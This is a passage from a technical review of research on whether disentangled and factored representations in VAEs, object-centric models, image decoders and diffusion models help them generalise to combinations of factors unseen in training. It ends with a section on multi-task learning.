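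They trained VAEs on images of a white circle, leaving out a central block that contained a quarter of the possible positions, and then encoded circles from that block. With the new decoder, the codes formed a nearly regular grid that continued through the missing block. With an ordinary decoder, the codes were highly entangled. Some of the regular grids lay at an angle to the latent axes, so those codes were factored but not disentangled, and their MIG scores were close to zero.

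This success has a narrow scope. The held-out tests varied at most two factors at once: the two coordinates, position and hue, or redness and greenness. The middle block also has training positions on every side, so an encoder can reach it by interpolation. When Watters and colleagues removed a corner block instead, the new decoder still helped, but the task was harder even though the training data included every horizontal and every vertical position.

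They also found a conflict between recombining factors and keeping latents independent. If some combinations never occur in training, the training codes have a gap, which makes the latents dependent. FactorVAE penalises dependence, and on images that varied in position and hue, it severely shrank the gap where the codes of the missing combinations belong.

### Squares that never appear on the right

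In 2021 Montero and colleagues ran harder tests with more factors. They trained an ordinary VAE, beta-VAEs with β = 8 and β = 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths, then checked whether each could reconstruct the images left out of training:

| Test | Left out of dSprites | Left out of Shapes3D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and rotations | Cylinders of one size and viewing angle, with floor, wall and object hues all in the upper half of the range | All models succeeded |
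| Recombination-to-range | Squares in the right half | Oblong objects with hues in the upper half of the range | All models failed |
| Extrapolation | Anything in the right half | Floor hues in the upper half of the range | All models failed |

Two other versions of recombination-to-range on dSprites, without large squares or without squares rotated by more than 90 degrees, gave similar results. (The second is an odd test, since a square turned by 100 degrees looks the same as one turned by 10.)

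The models varied widely in DCI disentanglement, which had no visible effect on whether they succeeded but did affect how they failed. Given a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, which keeps the average pixel error low. The more disentangled models replaced the square with the most similar shape they had seen in that place. On recombination-to-element, the entangled models often gave better reconstructions, because a beta-VAE with β = 12 tended to turn small ellipses into circles.

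None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so a better code might still have helped. To test this, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. This decoder had a lower reconstruction loss on the held-out images than the full models, but it still failed to draw the missing combinations. Deeper decoders with convolutions did no better. A perfect code is therefore not enough for recombination, at least with decoders of this kind.

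Another possibility was that plain reconstruction gives a network no reason to learn how factors combine. To test this, they devised a composition task. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. Training on this task produced fairly disentangled codes even with β = 1, but the pattern of successes and failures stayed the same:

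| Test | Disentanglement | Training loss | Loss on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

They concluded that both entangled and disentangled models succeed by interpolating between similar training images. This could also explain earlier successes such as SCAN's, because the SCAN paper does not make clear which combinations were missing from its training data.

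### Encoder errors and decoder errors

The decoder trained on true factor values shows that a decoder can fail even when its input is correct. It does not show whether encoders would give unseen combinations the right codes, as they did for circles in the middle of the image. *Lost in Latent Space*, the 2022 follow-up, examined the codes directly.

An encoder error is visible only if the code is regular enough to predict where a missing image belongs. Montero and colleagues obtained such codes with a stricter version of the composition task. If z₁ and z₂ are the codes of the two images, the decoder receives

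z₁·(1 − c) + z₂·c,

where c has one entry per latent. An entry of 1 takes that latent from the second image, and an entry of 0 keeps the first image's value. In one version the instruction fixes c, and in the other a small network learns to compute it. To change only the shape, the model has to store shape in latents that hold nothing else. The models shown in the main results typically scored above 0.95 on DCI disentanglement.

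In such a model, the codes for shape and horizontal position form a grid, with a row for each shape and a column for each position. A square on the right belongs where the "square" row meets the right-hand columns, but the encoder put the held-out squares elsewhere. Their codes were more scattered than those of training images and had shifted towards combinations the model had seen. The reconstructions usually had the correct position but the wrong shape.

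Two further experiments tested whether the decoder was to blame for these misplaced codes:

- They trained the encoder alone to output the true factor values, with no decoder at all.
- They trained a complete model on all of dSprites, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder for it without squares on the right. The frozen decoder already knew how to draw the missing images.

Both encoders still misplaced the held-out combinations. With the 2021 control, this means that each half of the model fails even when the other half is ideal. It also means that an encoder can separate the factors almost perfectly on the combinations it has seen and mix them on the rest, which limits what a disentanglement score can predict.

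### Factors that share pixels

Some held-out combinations posed little difficulty. The table shows results for a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE that matches only the overall distribution of codes to the prior. Each row gives results for the more disentangled of its two versions (fixed or learned c).

| Dataset | Left out of training | Disentanglement | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
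| dSprites | Squares in the right half | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | Pill shapes in half of the hues | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| Shapes3D | Some floor hues with some wall hues | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's positions on one axis | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the two factors determine the same pixels. In Shapes3D, the floor and the walls occupy separate areas, so a network can learn one rule that maps floor pixels to floor hue and another that maps wall pixels to wall hue. Both rules still work when the two hues appear together for the first time. The researchers call such factors non-interactive.

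Shape and position interact because both determine whether a given pixel is white, so no fixed set of pixels indicates "square". The same pixel may be a corner of the object in one image, its middle in the next and background in a third. The network has to learn what squares have in common across positions, but it can fit the training data without learning this for positions where squares never appear. Shape and object colour also interact, because the object's outline determines which pixels take its colour.

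The amount of missing data does not explain the MPI3D results. After the researchers removed two confusing shapes from the dataset, the successful test left out about a sixth of the remaining images and the failed test about an eighth. On Shapes3D, however, the failed test left out roughly twice as many images as the successful one. Success there also depended on the model, since the version with fixed c had a test loss of 32.9 on the floor and wall hues.

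The account does not cover everything. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions also determine the same pixels, yet the Spatial Broadcast decoder handled circles in the missing middle block. Interpolation probably explains that success, because Montero and colleagues reproduced it and then found how easily it breaks:

| Images | Left out of training | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
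| Circles | Middle of the image | 116 | 158 |
| Circles | One corner | 114 | 4,313 |
| Triangles and squares | Triangles in the middle | 130 | 268 |
| Triangles and squares | Triangles in one corner | 129 | 524 |

With a second shape in the dataset, the encoder misplaced triangles even in the middle block, where it had seen squares. The positive result of 2019 therefore did not hold with a third factor.

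They also tested whether the problem arose because shape is categorical while the latents are continuous. CascadeVAE, which has discrete latents for categories, also replaced held-out squares with other shapes. This test is weak because the model did not disentangle shape well even on its training images. Another model, which represents each factor by a learned group of transformations, recombined floor and wall hues but failed when shape was one of the factors.

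### Predicting factor values with 17 methods

A network that misdraws an image may still have recognised what is in it. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, dropped reconstruction and measured how accurately a model predicts the factor values of each image. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, which fall into three groups:

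- unsupervised and weakly supervised encoders (the beta-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL), which they froze before training a small neural network to read out the factors
- networks trained directly on factor labels, from plain convolutional networks to designs with built-in rotation symmetry
- large networks pretrained on photographs and then fine-tuned.

The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, real images from MPI3D, and CelebGlow, a new set of generated faces that vary in properties such as age, smile and hair colour. About 30% of each dataset was used for training and the rest for testing. In the composition split, the test images combined factor values that had appeared only separately in training. Another split left intermediate values out of training, and a third left out the upper end of each factor's range. A random split served as the baseline. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect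 predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

Performance generally fell on all three systematic splits, whatever the architecture or supervision, and it fell most on MPI3D. Models still coped fairly well with new combinations and intermediate values on Shapes3D, and these two splits caused only slight drops on CelebGlow. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object always occupy roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it first has to find the robot's fingertip. This difference is similar to the distinction between interactive and non-interactive factors.

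When only one factor took values outside its training range, the models still predicted the other factors about as well as usual, though less consistently. Their predictions for the unfamiliar factor moved towards that factor's average in the training data. This resembles the shifted codes in *Lost in Latent Space*, but here the values were new, so the models were failing to extrapolate.

Among the four frozen encoders, DCI disentanglement had a correlation of 0.63 with R², though this varied between datasets and splits. The supervised networks still did better overall. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the readout network a perfectly disentangled code for every image, including the test images, and R² was at least 0.99. The readout can therefore handle new combinations if the encoder represents them correctly, but the encoder fails to do this.

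### A random split and a simple readout

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, also measured how well factors could be predicted, but used only a linear readout trained on few labels. They argued that a powerful readout trained on many labels could do well on almost any representation, even the raw image, which would hide differences between encoders.

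They compared the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE with an "emergent language" autoencoder, whose encoder converts each image into a sequence of up to ten discrete symbols and whose decoder reads the symbols in order and reconstructs the image. They trained the encoders on a random 10% of dSprites or MPI3D and used the other 90% as the test set.

Raising β worsened predictions on the test images, and disentanglement scores did not predict which codes would do well. Layers just before or after the latents supported better predictions than the latents themselves, although the training objective encourages disentangling only in the latents. The emergent language models did best, especially when images and labels were scarce. Gradient-boosted trees gave broadly the same results as the linear readout.

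The random split used by Xu and colleagues is a much milder test of recombination than the others. Every test image is a new combination of all the factors, but every pair of factor values still appears in training. The study restricted dSprites to rotations below 90 degrees, which leaves 1,920 images of squares at each horizontal position, and about 192 of them would be in the training set. Most test images also have a close neighbour in the training set. An image can have up to eight neighbours that differ by one step in size, rotation or position, and for an image with all eight, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The study therefore tests generalisation from sparse data more than the ability to combine "square" with "right".

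### Why the conclusions differ

The studies disagree most about whether disentanglement helps generalisation. In 2021 Montero and colleagues found that it made no difference, Schott and colleagues found a positive correlation, and Xu and colleagues found that more pressure to disentangle was harmful. The disagreement comes partly from the measures used.

The correlation of 0.63 is partly a result of how disentanglement was measured. Schott and colleagues computed DCI disentanglement from the codes of training and test images together, most of which were test images. An encoder that encodes new combinations incorrectly therefore tends to score lower on both measures. We cannot tell from this correlation whether disentangling the training images would help with new ones.

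The two readout studies also varied different things. One raised β within a single method, which may have hurt results simply because a large β can make a code drop factors that change few pixels. The other compared the beta-VAE with methods that learn from pairs or sequences. Those methods also have a different training signal, so a better code may contain more information as well as being more disentangled.

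Evaluating a model by its reconstructed images can also give a different result from evaluating it by the factor values a readout predicts. If a network reconstructs a square on the right as an ellipse in the same place, the image is wrong, but a readout could still get the position right.

The choice of held-out factors seems to matter at least as much as the measure. Schott and colleagues never held out combinations involving shape, because shapes have no natural order, but most of the failures that Montero and colleagues reported involved shape. Träuble and colleagues' models reconstructed unseen combinations of object size and viewing angle, which also did not involve shape. Given this difference, the results on systematic splits are fairly consistent. Networks often recombine factors that can be inferred from separate parts of the image, but often fail when two factors jointly produce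 the same part.

### Models that divide the image into objects

If shared pixels are the obstacle, a model that first separates an object from its surroundings might do better. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested Slot Attention, which represents an image with several vectors called slots. The slots compete for patches of the image, so each tends to collect the patches of one object. The decoder draws each slot separately, with a mask that determines which pixels that slot controls, and then combines the results.

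They compared it with a Wasserstein autoencoder on two recombination-to-range tests. The table gives the squared pixel error per image:

| Left out of training | Slot Attention: training | Test | Autoencoder: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: pill shapes in half of the hues | 1.6 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 180.3 |
| dSprites: hearts at half of the rotations | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |

Slot Attention clearly passed the first test, since reconstructions with errors below 20 on Shapes3D usually look identical to the original. The test used the same combination of shape and colour that the disentangled models had failed on in 2022. On the second test, Slot Attention drew recognisable hearts at roughly the right angle but got the details wrong. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, a dSprites error below 10 should be invisible, so small but important mistakes, such as a misshapen dip in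 the heart, barely affect the average error.

Montero and colleagues suspected that the training data lacked parts the model needed. No other shape in dSprites has a dip like the heart's, so removing half of the heart's rotations also removes every example of a dip at those angles. To test this, they built a dataset from the 12 pentominoes, the shapes made by joining five equal squares edge to edge. All of them consist of straight lines and right angles, so when one shape's rotations are missing, the other shapes still include these parts at every angle.

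For this dataset they simplified the model to a single slot, which has to separate one object from the background. They left out half of the rotations of four shapes. The single-slot model redrew these shapes correctly at the missing angles, with an error of 2.2 compared with 1.1 on familiar combinations. The autoencoder's error rose from 5.3 to 10.6, and its pictures were often wrong, so the new data alone did not solve the problem. Because the experiment changed the model and the number of shapes as well as the local features, it is not a clean test of why Slot Attention had struggled with the hearts. They also trained only one model per test, although preliminary runs with several models had shown no significant differences.

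The single-slot model could even redraw shapes that were absent from training. The error was 2.5 with one new shape and 2.6 with three, but rose to 6.4 with six. This goes beyond recombining known factor values, because a latent that recorded which known shape was present would have no value for a new one. The model more likely assembles each picture from familiar edges and corners.

Its code supports that interpretation. A linear classifier could not reliably identify the shape from the slot, even on training images. A more flexible classifier was 98% accurate on familiar combinations but only 50% accurate on the held-out rotations that the model had redrawn correctly. The squared error in predicting the rotation angle also rose from 0.02 to 0.42. The model had therefore passed a recombination test that disentangled autoencoders failed, even though shape and rotation could not be read reliably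 from its code in new combinations.

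## Image generators that fail even when given the factors, 2024 to 2026

In 2021 Montero and colleagues found that a decoder trained on the true factor values still could not generate combinations missing from its training data. This did not explain what goes wrong inside the decoder. In 2025 Liang and colleagues looked for the cause in a much simpler case, a single blob that varies only in position.

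### A decoder that draws several blobs

Their decoder receives the blob's exact coordinates and outputs a 28 by 28 pixel image, so any failure can't come from an encoder. They left out of training every blob whose centre fell in a square region, either in the middle of the image or in one corner, but every horizontal and every vertical position still appeared in training. The main decoder had four convolutional layers, and a fully connected decoder gave similar results.

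Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the coordinates. In the simplest, two units carry the values of x and y. In another, each coordinate has 28 units of its own, and the units near the correct value are active. All the versions keep x and y in separate units, and all failed. Close to the edge of the missing block, where a new blob overlaps with training blobs, the decoder sometimes drew the new blob correctly. Further in, the decoder drew several blobs, which lined up with either the correct column or the correct row.

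This pattern suggested that the decoder was adding up memorised images that share one coordinate with the requested pair. To check, the researchers gave it the correct code for x with the average of the training codes for y, then the correct code for y with the average of the training codes for x. The sum of the two resulting images was close to what the decoder drew for the unseen pair.

They also described the pattern with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity between any two inputs. If the decoder retrieves every memory that matches in at least one coordinate, the kernel is

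K = κ_x + κ_y − κ_x·κ_y,

where κ_x is 1 if the two blobs have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κ_y does the same for y. Take an unseen blob at (14, 14) and a training blob at (14, 3). They share x, so K = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Correct drawings of the two would not overlap at all, so their similarity should be close to zero, as it is in the product κ_x·κ_y. When Liang and colleagues measured the overlap between the decoder's images for unseen and for training positions, the result looked like the first kernel, apart from some smearing caused by the width of the blobs.

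The decoder therefore makes some use of the separate codes, because it finds matches for x and y independently, but it adds the matches when it should multiply them.

The same thing happens with a single factor. The researchers trained a decoder to draw one handwritten "4" at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it produced a blend of the pictures at 160 and 200 degrees.

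### Where the coordinates get mixed

To follow the coordinates through the network, Liang and colleagues calculated how each layer's activity changes when x or y moves slightly. If c_x and c_y are the two directions of change, their factorisation score is

1 − |c_x·c_y| / (‖c_x‖² + ‖c_y‖²).

The score is 1 when the directions are at right angles and 0.5, its lowest possible value, when they coincide and have equal length. Both the score and the accuracy of a linear readout of x and y fell gradually from layer to layer. The layers also stretched and compressed the plane of coordinates unevenly, especially inside the missing block.

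Their explanation is geometrical. The coordinates fill a flat square, while the training images form a curved surface with a hole in it, in a space of 784 dimensions. The layers have to bend the square into that surface, and the training loss does not constrain what happens in the hole. Because the layers expand a few dimensions into hundreds, they can also fit the training images in many ways that mix x with y. Consistent with this, the score dropped more sharply in shallow decoders that received only two numbers, since these have fewer layers in which to make the expansion.

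The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. Fully connected decoders distorted the missing block in the opposite direction and also failed. In the experiment with the rotated "4", the internal codes stayed smooth across the missing angles, but the decoder still blended memorised examples. Distortion may make recombination harder, but it isn't necessary for this kind of failure.

### Two ways to make the decoder compose

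Both remedies that worked make the network represent each coordinate as a picture. In one, each value of x and each value of y gets its own image-sized matrix, and later layers combine the matrix for x with the matrix for y. Each matrix is a weighted sum of terms, each the product of a profile down the rows and a profile across the columns. The loss includes an entropy penalty, which keeps the matrix's rank low by concentrating the weight on a few terms, and a variance penalty, which discourages the profiles from varying.

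With both penalties, the matrices turned into stripes. For example, the matrix for x = 14 was a vertical band at column 14. The decoder could then draw blobs in the missing block, even when the block was in a corner. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on missing ones, so giving each coordinate its own picture was not enough. The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly, while the variance penalty alone helped a lot but raised the training error.

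A likely reason is that a stripe and a blob both have rank one, because each is the product of one row profile and one column profile. A low-rank penalty therefore cannot rule out a matrix that stores a memorised blob. The variance penalty can rule it out, since a stripe is constant along one direction and a blob is not. The remedy thus depends on a penalty that happens to suit the shape of these two factors.

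The other remedy changes the training data instead of the decoder. Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes, one for each column and one for each row, with the unused coordinate set to −1. A decoder trained only on stripes drew both stripes when given a new pair (x, y), and they crossed at the right place. When the training set also included some blobs from outside the missing block, the decoder drew proper blobs inside the block as well. Neurons in its early layers responded to stripes, and those in later layers responded to where stripes cross.

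The stripes greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For images with sides of N pixels, Liang and colleagues counted how many training images the decoder needed to get x and y right 90% of the time, judging the position by the darkest pixel. With blobs alone, the number grew roughly as N³. With 2N stripes added, about 7N blobs were enough, for a total of about 9N images. Doubling the side of the image therefore multiplies the data needed by about eight with blobs alone, but only by about two with stripes added.

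It is unclear how far these results extend. The task has two factors of the same kind, and each can be drawn by itself as a stripe. Many other factors can't be isolated this way, since drawing a square, for example, also requires choosing its position and size. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their remedies would work everywhere, and they leave tests on the standard disentanglement datasets to later work. The older decoder by Watters and colleagues, which gives every pixel its own coordinates, arguably used a related idea, and it also worked best on simple shapes.

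### Do diffusion models factorise position?

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At each noise level, the network in effect estimates the score, the direction of change that makes a noisy image more probable fastest.

Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, trained diffusion models to draw a blob at given coordinates. Early in training, the internal codes had no clear structure, and the models drew either no blob or several. The codes then formed a disordered two-dimensional sheet, and the models drew one blob in the wrong place. Finally, the sheet became ordered, and the models drew the blob in the right place.

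The researchers also made the training positions ten times denser horizontally than vertically. If the model learned the coordinates separately, it should have learned x better than y. Instead it was generally more accurate on y, and the quality of the codes for x and y rose and fell together. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the model encodes x and y jointly.

Liang, Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test later that year in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*. For an ordinary blob, a joint code and a factored code can both look like a flat sheet. The researchers therefore made a blob that leaves the image at one edge reappear at the opposite edge, which turns each coordinate into a circle. A factored code then needs four dimensions, two for each circle, whereas a joint code can form a doughnut in three.

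The trained model's code had four prominent dimensions, with x and y in mostly orthogonal subspaces, which suggests a factored code. But in an ideal factored code, the planes containing the circle for y are parallel across values of x, whereas in the model they were closer to orthogonal. Liang and colleagues call the code "hyper-factorized" because the model represents neighbouring values of a coordinate almost as separate categories. Since the subspace for y changes with x, one could equally call the code only partly factored.

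They then trained models on crosses, each the sum of a vertical stripe at position x and a horizontal stripe at position y, and left out all crosses with x or y between 13 and 19 on a 32-pixel grid. When only x was in the missing range, the model still put the horizontal stripe at the right height but misplaced the vertical one. They concluded that diffusion models compose well but interpolate poorly.

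This result is compatible with that of the decoder that drew several blobs, because the images differ. A network that merely adds up memorised images sharing one coordinate would get a cross nearly right, since a cross is a sum of stripes, but it would fail on a blob, which is a product of stripes. Liang and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that diffusion models trained on blobs also drew several of them when given an unseen position.

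### The order in which combinations appear

Diffusion models can succeed on some small sets of combinations. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, for eight combinations in all. The training set had four of them: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The model received labels that specified exactly which properties to draw.

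The model first learned the training combinations. Around epoch 20, it began to correctly draw combinations that differed from the nearest training combination in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared rather suddenly around epoch 40, because the model was slow to learn to change colour and an image is correct only if every property is right.

A simple calculation reproduces this delay. If the model has a chance p of acquiring each of n skills at every step, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

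(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, the chance of having one given skill is 65% after 10 steps and 88% after 20. The chance of having all three skills is 28% after 10 steps and 68% after 20. Progress on the separate properties is smoother, so some of the suddenness comes from scoring the picture as a whole.

The combinations in the training data also matter. In another experiment, the only small object in the training set was a blue triangle. The model drew small triangles when the label specified small circles, although the training set contained plenty of circles. Fine-tuning on some of the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes erased what the model had already learned. Okawa and colleagues found broadly the same order of learning on photographs of celebrities labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. They attributed the one exception to the imbalance between women and men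 in the data.

### When adding scores gives the right image

So far, one model has received a new combination of labels. Another approach combines the outputs of several models, or of one model with several different labels, while the image is being generated. The usual recipe starts from the score of a background distribution, s_b, and adds the change due to each concept:

s = s_b + Σ (s_i − s_b).

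In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the background density p_b by a ratio p_i/p_b for every concept.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, worked out when this is guaranteed to work. Their condition, called factorised conditionals, has three parts:

1. The pixels split into regions that don't overlap, one for each concept and one for the rest of the image.
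2. In the background distribution, the regions are statistically independent.
3. Each concept's distribution matches the background everywhere except in its own region, which is independent of the others.

The ratio p_i/p_b then depends only on region i, so multiplying by it replaces only the contents of that region. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel separately, so this holds at every noise level, and an ordinary sampler generates the right images. Placing objects at separate locations in an empty scene nearly meets the condition. The horizontal and vertical positions of a blob don't meet it because they determine the same pixels, like the interactive factors of Montero and colleagues.

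Whether composition works depends heavily on the choice of background. Bradley and colleagues trained models on scenes with one object at a given location, then tried to compose up to nine objects. With an empty scene as the background, this worked for several objects before the images deteriorated. It failed completely, often producing no objects, when the background was scenes containing one object at a random location. In that case, a concept's distribution differs from the background at every location, not just the object's own.

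The theory extends to features that don't correspond to sets of pixels, such as style and content. If some smooth, invertible map leads to a feature space where the condition holds, the formula defines the right distribution, even if the map is unknown. But an ordinary diffusion sampler is guaranteed to reach that distribution only if the map is orthogonal, like a rotation. Other maps change the noise, so composing the noisy distributions no longer gives the same result as adding noise to the composed distribution. A disentangled feature space can therefore exist without giving a practical way to generate the combinations.

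Bradley and colleagues could compose yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. More elaborate samplers didn't help. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel, and blue, cyan and magenta objects look much like the background in that channel.

All this assumes that the models have learned the right score for each concept, which they may not if some combinations are missing. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits and used classifiers to check whether generated images had the requested digit and colour:

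| Combinations in training | Both labels given together | Separate scores added |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some | 33.14% | 7.40% |

If most of the fours in training are green, the learned score for "four" also pushes the image towards green, so adding the score for "pink" pushes it towards two colours at once. Gaudi and colleagues propose an extra training loss that penalises mismatches between the distribution for a pair of labels and the one implied by the separate labels. This loss improved results most when combinations were missing or when the request excluded a property. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lets a single model handle each factor during generation instead of summing scores, so there is no need to correct for overlaps.

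### Training on recombined images

The methods above need labels for the concepts. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (Wang, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn, without labels, parts that recombine well. An encoder splits each image into several latent vectors, and the diffusion model averages the predictions it makes from each one. During training, the method also generates images by combining some vectors from one image with the rest from another. A discriminator learns to distinguish these mixed images from images generated from a single source, and the generator learns to make mixed images that the discriminator classifies as single-source.

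The researchers compared the method with the same kind of model without a discriminator, using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better):

| Dataset | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 82.7 ± 19.4 | 44.0 ± 0.8 |
| Falcor3D (rendered rooms) | 157.1 ± 9.5 | 130.2 ± 3.6 |
| Virtual KITTI (street scenes) | 88.5 ± 3.8 | 84.2 ± 0.2 |
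| CLEVR (simple objects) | 25.7 ± 3.8 | 24.2 ± 0.2 |

The gain is large for faces and small for CLEVR, where it is less than the spread between runs. Wang and colleagues also recombined videos of a simulated robot arm and had the robot follow the results. In two scenes, adding the discriminator increased the range of arm positions the robot explored, by 36% in one and 74% in the other. The robot first had to pick up the object by copying a demonstration, because recombined plans often failed at the grasp.

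These scores measure realism, and the experiments did not systematically hold out combinations. A generator could also fool the discriminator by ignoring the swapped vectors, although the reconstruction loss discourages this. When the researchers gave the discriminator too much weight, the vectors lost their distinct meanings.

### Why plain diffusion models fail to extrapolate

Adding scores can fail because of the sampler or because of errors in the scores. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Even with perfect scores, adding them at intermediate noise levels can lead the sampler to the wrong distribution. Feynman-Kac correction reduces this error by generating many candidates (particles) in parallel, and repeatedly copying those that fit the target and dropping the rest. It cannot fix scores that the model has learned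 incorrectly.

Their main test uses points in a plane instead of images. One source distribution has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other has the reverse. The composition multiplies the two densities and divides by a base density. The variance of the base determines whether the factorised conditionals hold and whether the target lies where the sources have plenty of data.

If the base has variance 1 in both directions, the target has variance 10 in both. About 12% of the target's points are more than 3 units from the centre in both directions, compared with less than 0.1% in either source. The model was trained on points far out horizontally and points far out vertically, but on almost none that are both.

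The table gives the distance between generated and true samples (lower is better) for models trained on 10,000 points and for exact scores from the formula. "Corrected" means Feynman-Kac correction with 256 particles.

| Base variance | Factorised? | Target well covered? | Learned | Learned, corrected | Exact | Exact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
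| 20 | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | No | No | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With a base variance of 1.1, the correct target has variance 5.2, but adding exact scores and sampling without fresh noise gives 9.1. The correction removes nearly all of this kind of error if the scores are exact. With learned scores, it makes the results much worse, because the scores must be estimated in regions with almost no training data, and the correction then favours candidates based on those estimates. Soiffer and colleagues proved that there is nothing to correct when the conditionals are factorised, so any adjustment the method makes in that case comes from errors in the scores.

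The worst figures in the table therefore come from applying the correction to inaccurate scores. Adding the learned scores without the correction gave far smaller errors, though the error in the factorised case was still more than three times that with exact scores. Using one network for all the sources also gave better compositions than training a separate network for each.

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no change to the sampler alone can solve the problem efficiently. They have not proved this, and their evidence covers only models with standard training. They suggest changing the training or the architecture, for instance by using models that represent objects separately.

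They also tried pictures of rooms, combining a couch with either a painting, which hangs on the wall, or a coffee table, which has to fit on the floor with the couch. When the training data included many rooms with both objects, correction with 16 particles produced both combinations. When such rooms were scarce, couches and paintings sometimes appeared together, but couches and coffee tables never did, and many of the images were badly warped. The scarce rooms still made up about 1.7% of each training distribution, so the models failed on a combination that was rare in training but not absent.

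## Factored codes in networks trained for other ends, 2021 to 2026

The image generators that failed on new combinations received the factors, or labels for them, as input. Many other networks encode separate factors in separate directions of their code, even though they never receive the factors and their loss has no term that rewards separating them. Most of these codes are factored rather than disentangled.

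### Many tasks over the same variables

A network that performs one task can discard whatever the task doesn't need. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, reasoned that a network with several tasks would have to keep more factors, and might also represent them separately. They created ten tasks for each of three datasets, dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. Each task was to predict the output of a fixed random network that took the true factor values as input. The ten tasks shared one encoder, and each had its own small network on top.

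The code shared across tasks usually had much higher disentanglement scores than the codes of untrained networks or of networks trained on one task. Part of this gain probably arose because the shared code held more information, since a code that has lost a factor can't score well on that factor. When the researchers trained decoders on the frozen codes, only the shared code gave images that closely resembled the originals. Disentangled codes improved performance on the tasks on some datasets but not others.

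Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied the geometry of the code instead. They turned five hidden variables into a deliberately tangled input, with activity spread over about 190 dimensions. They then trained a feedforward network on a set of yes-or-no tasks. In each task, the network had to report which side of a random flat boundary the stimulus lay on in the space of the hidden variables. Finally, they trained a linear readout of one variable on half of that space and tested it on the other half.

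The readout applied to the tangled input did well in the half it was trained on and failed in the other. The network's code depended on the number of tasks. With one task it collapsed onto a line, and with two it formed a flat sheet that captured two mixtures of the variables. Once there were at least as many tasks as hidden variables, the code represented all five variables linearly, and readouts transferred between the halves. Reinforcement learning gave similar codes, as did training where most tasks had little to do with the hidden variables.

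### Why enough tasks fix the code

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that such a code must appear in any system that performs the tasks optimally on noisy data. The system receives a series of noisy observations of one hidden point, such as a blob's position, and outputs the probability that the point lies beyond each boundary. If the boundaries are flat and the noise is Gaussian, the argument has three steps:

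1. After t observations with noise σ, the best estimate of the point has an uncertainty of σ/√t.
2. If that estimate lies a distance d beyond a boundary, the probability that the true point is also beyond it is Φ(d√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Each correct probability therefore reveals a distance, and enough distances from boundaries in different directions fix the estimate.

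For example, suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 and the two tasks are to decide whether x > 0 and whether x + y > 0. Probabilities of 84% and 97.7% correspond to one and two units of uncertainty, so the estimate lies 0.1 beyond the first boundary and 0.2 beyond the second. This gives x = 0.1 and y = 0.2·√2 − 0.1 ≈ 0.18. In general, there must be at least as many tasks as hidden variables.

The argument requires noisy observations. If the observations were exact, the correct outputs would be 0 or 1, which indicate which side of each boundary a point is on but not how far it is from the boundary. The two tasks in the example would then distinguish only four regions of the plane.

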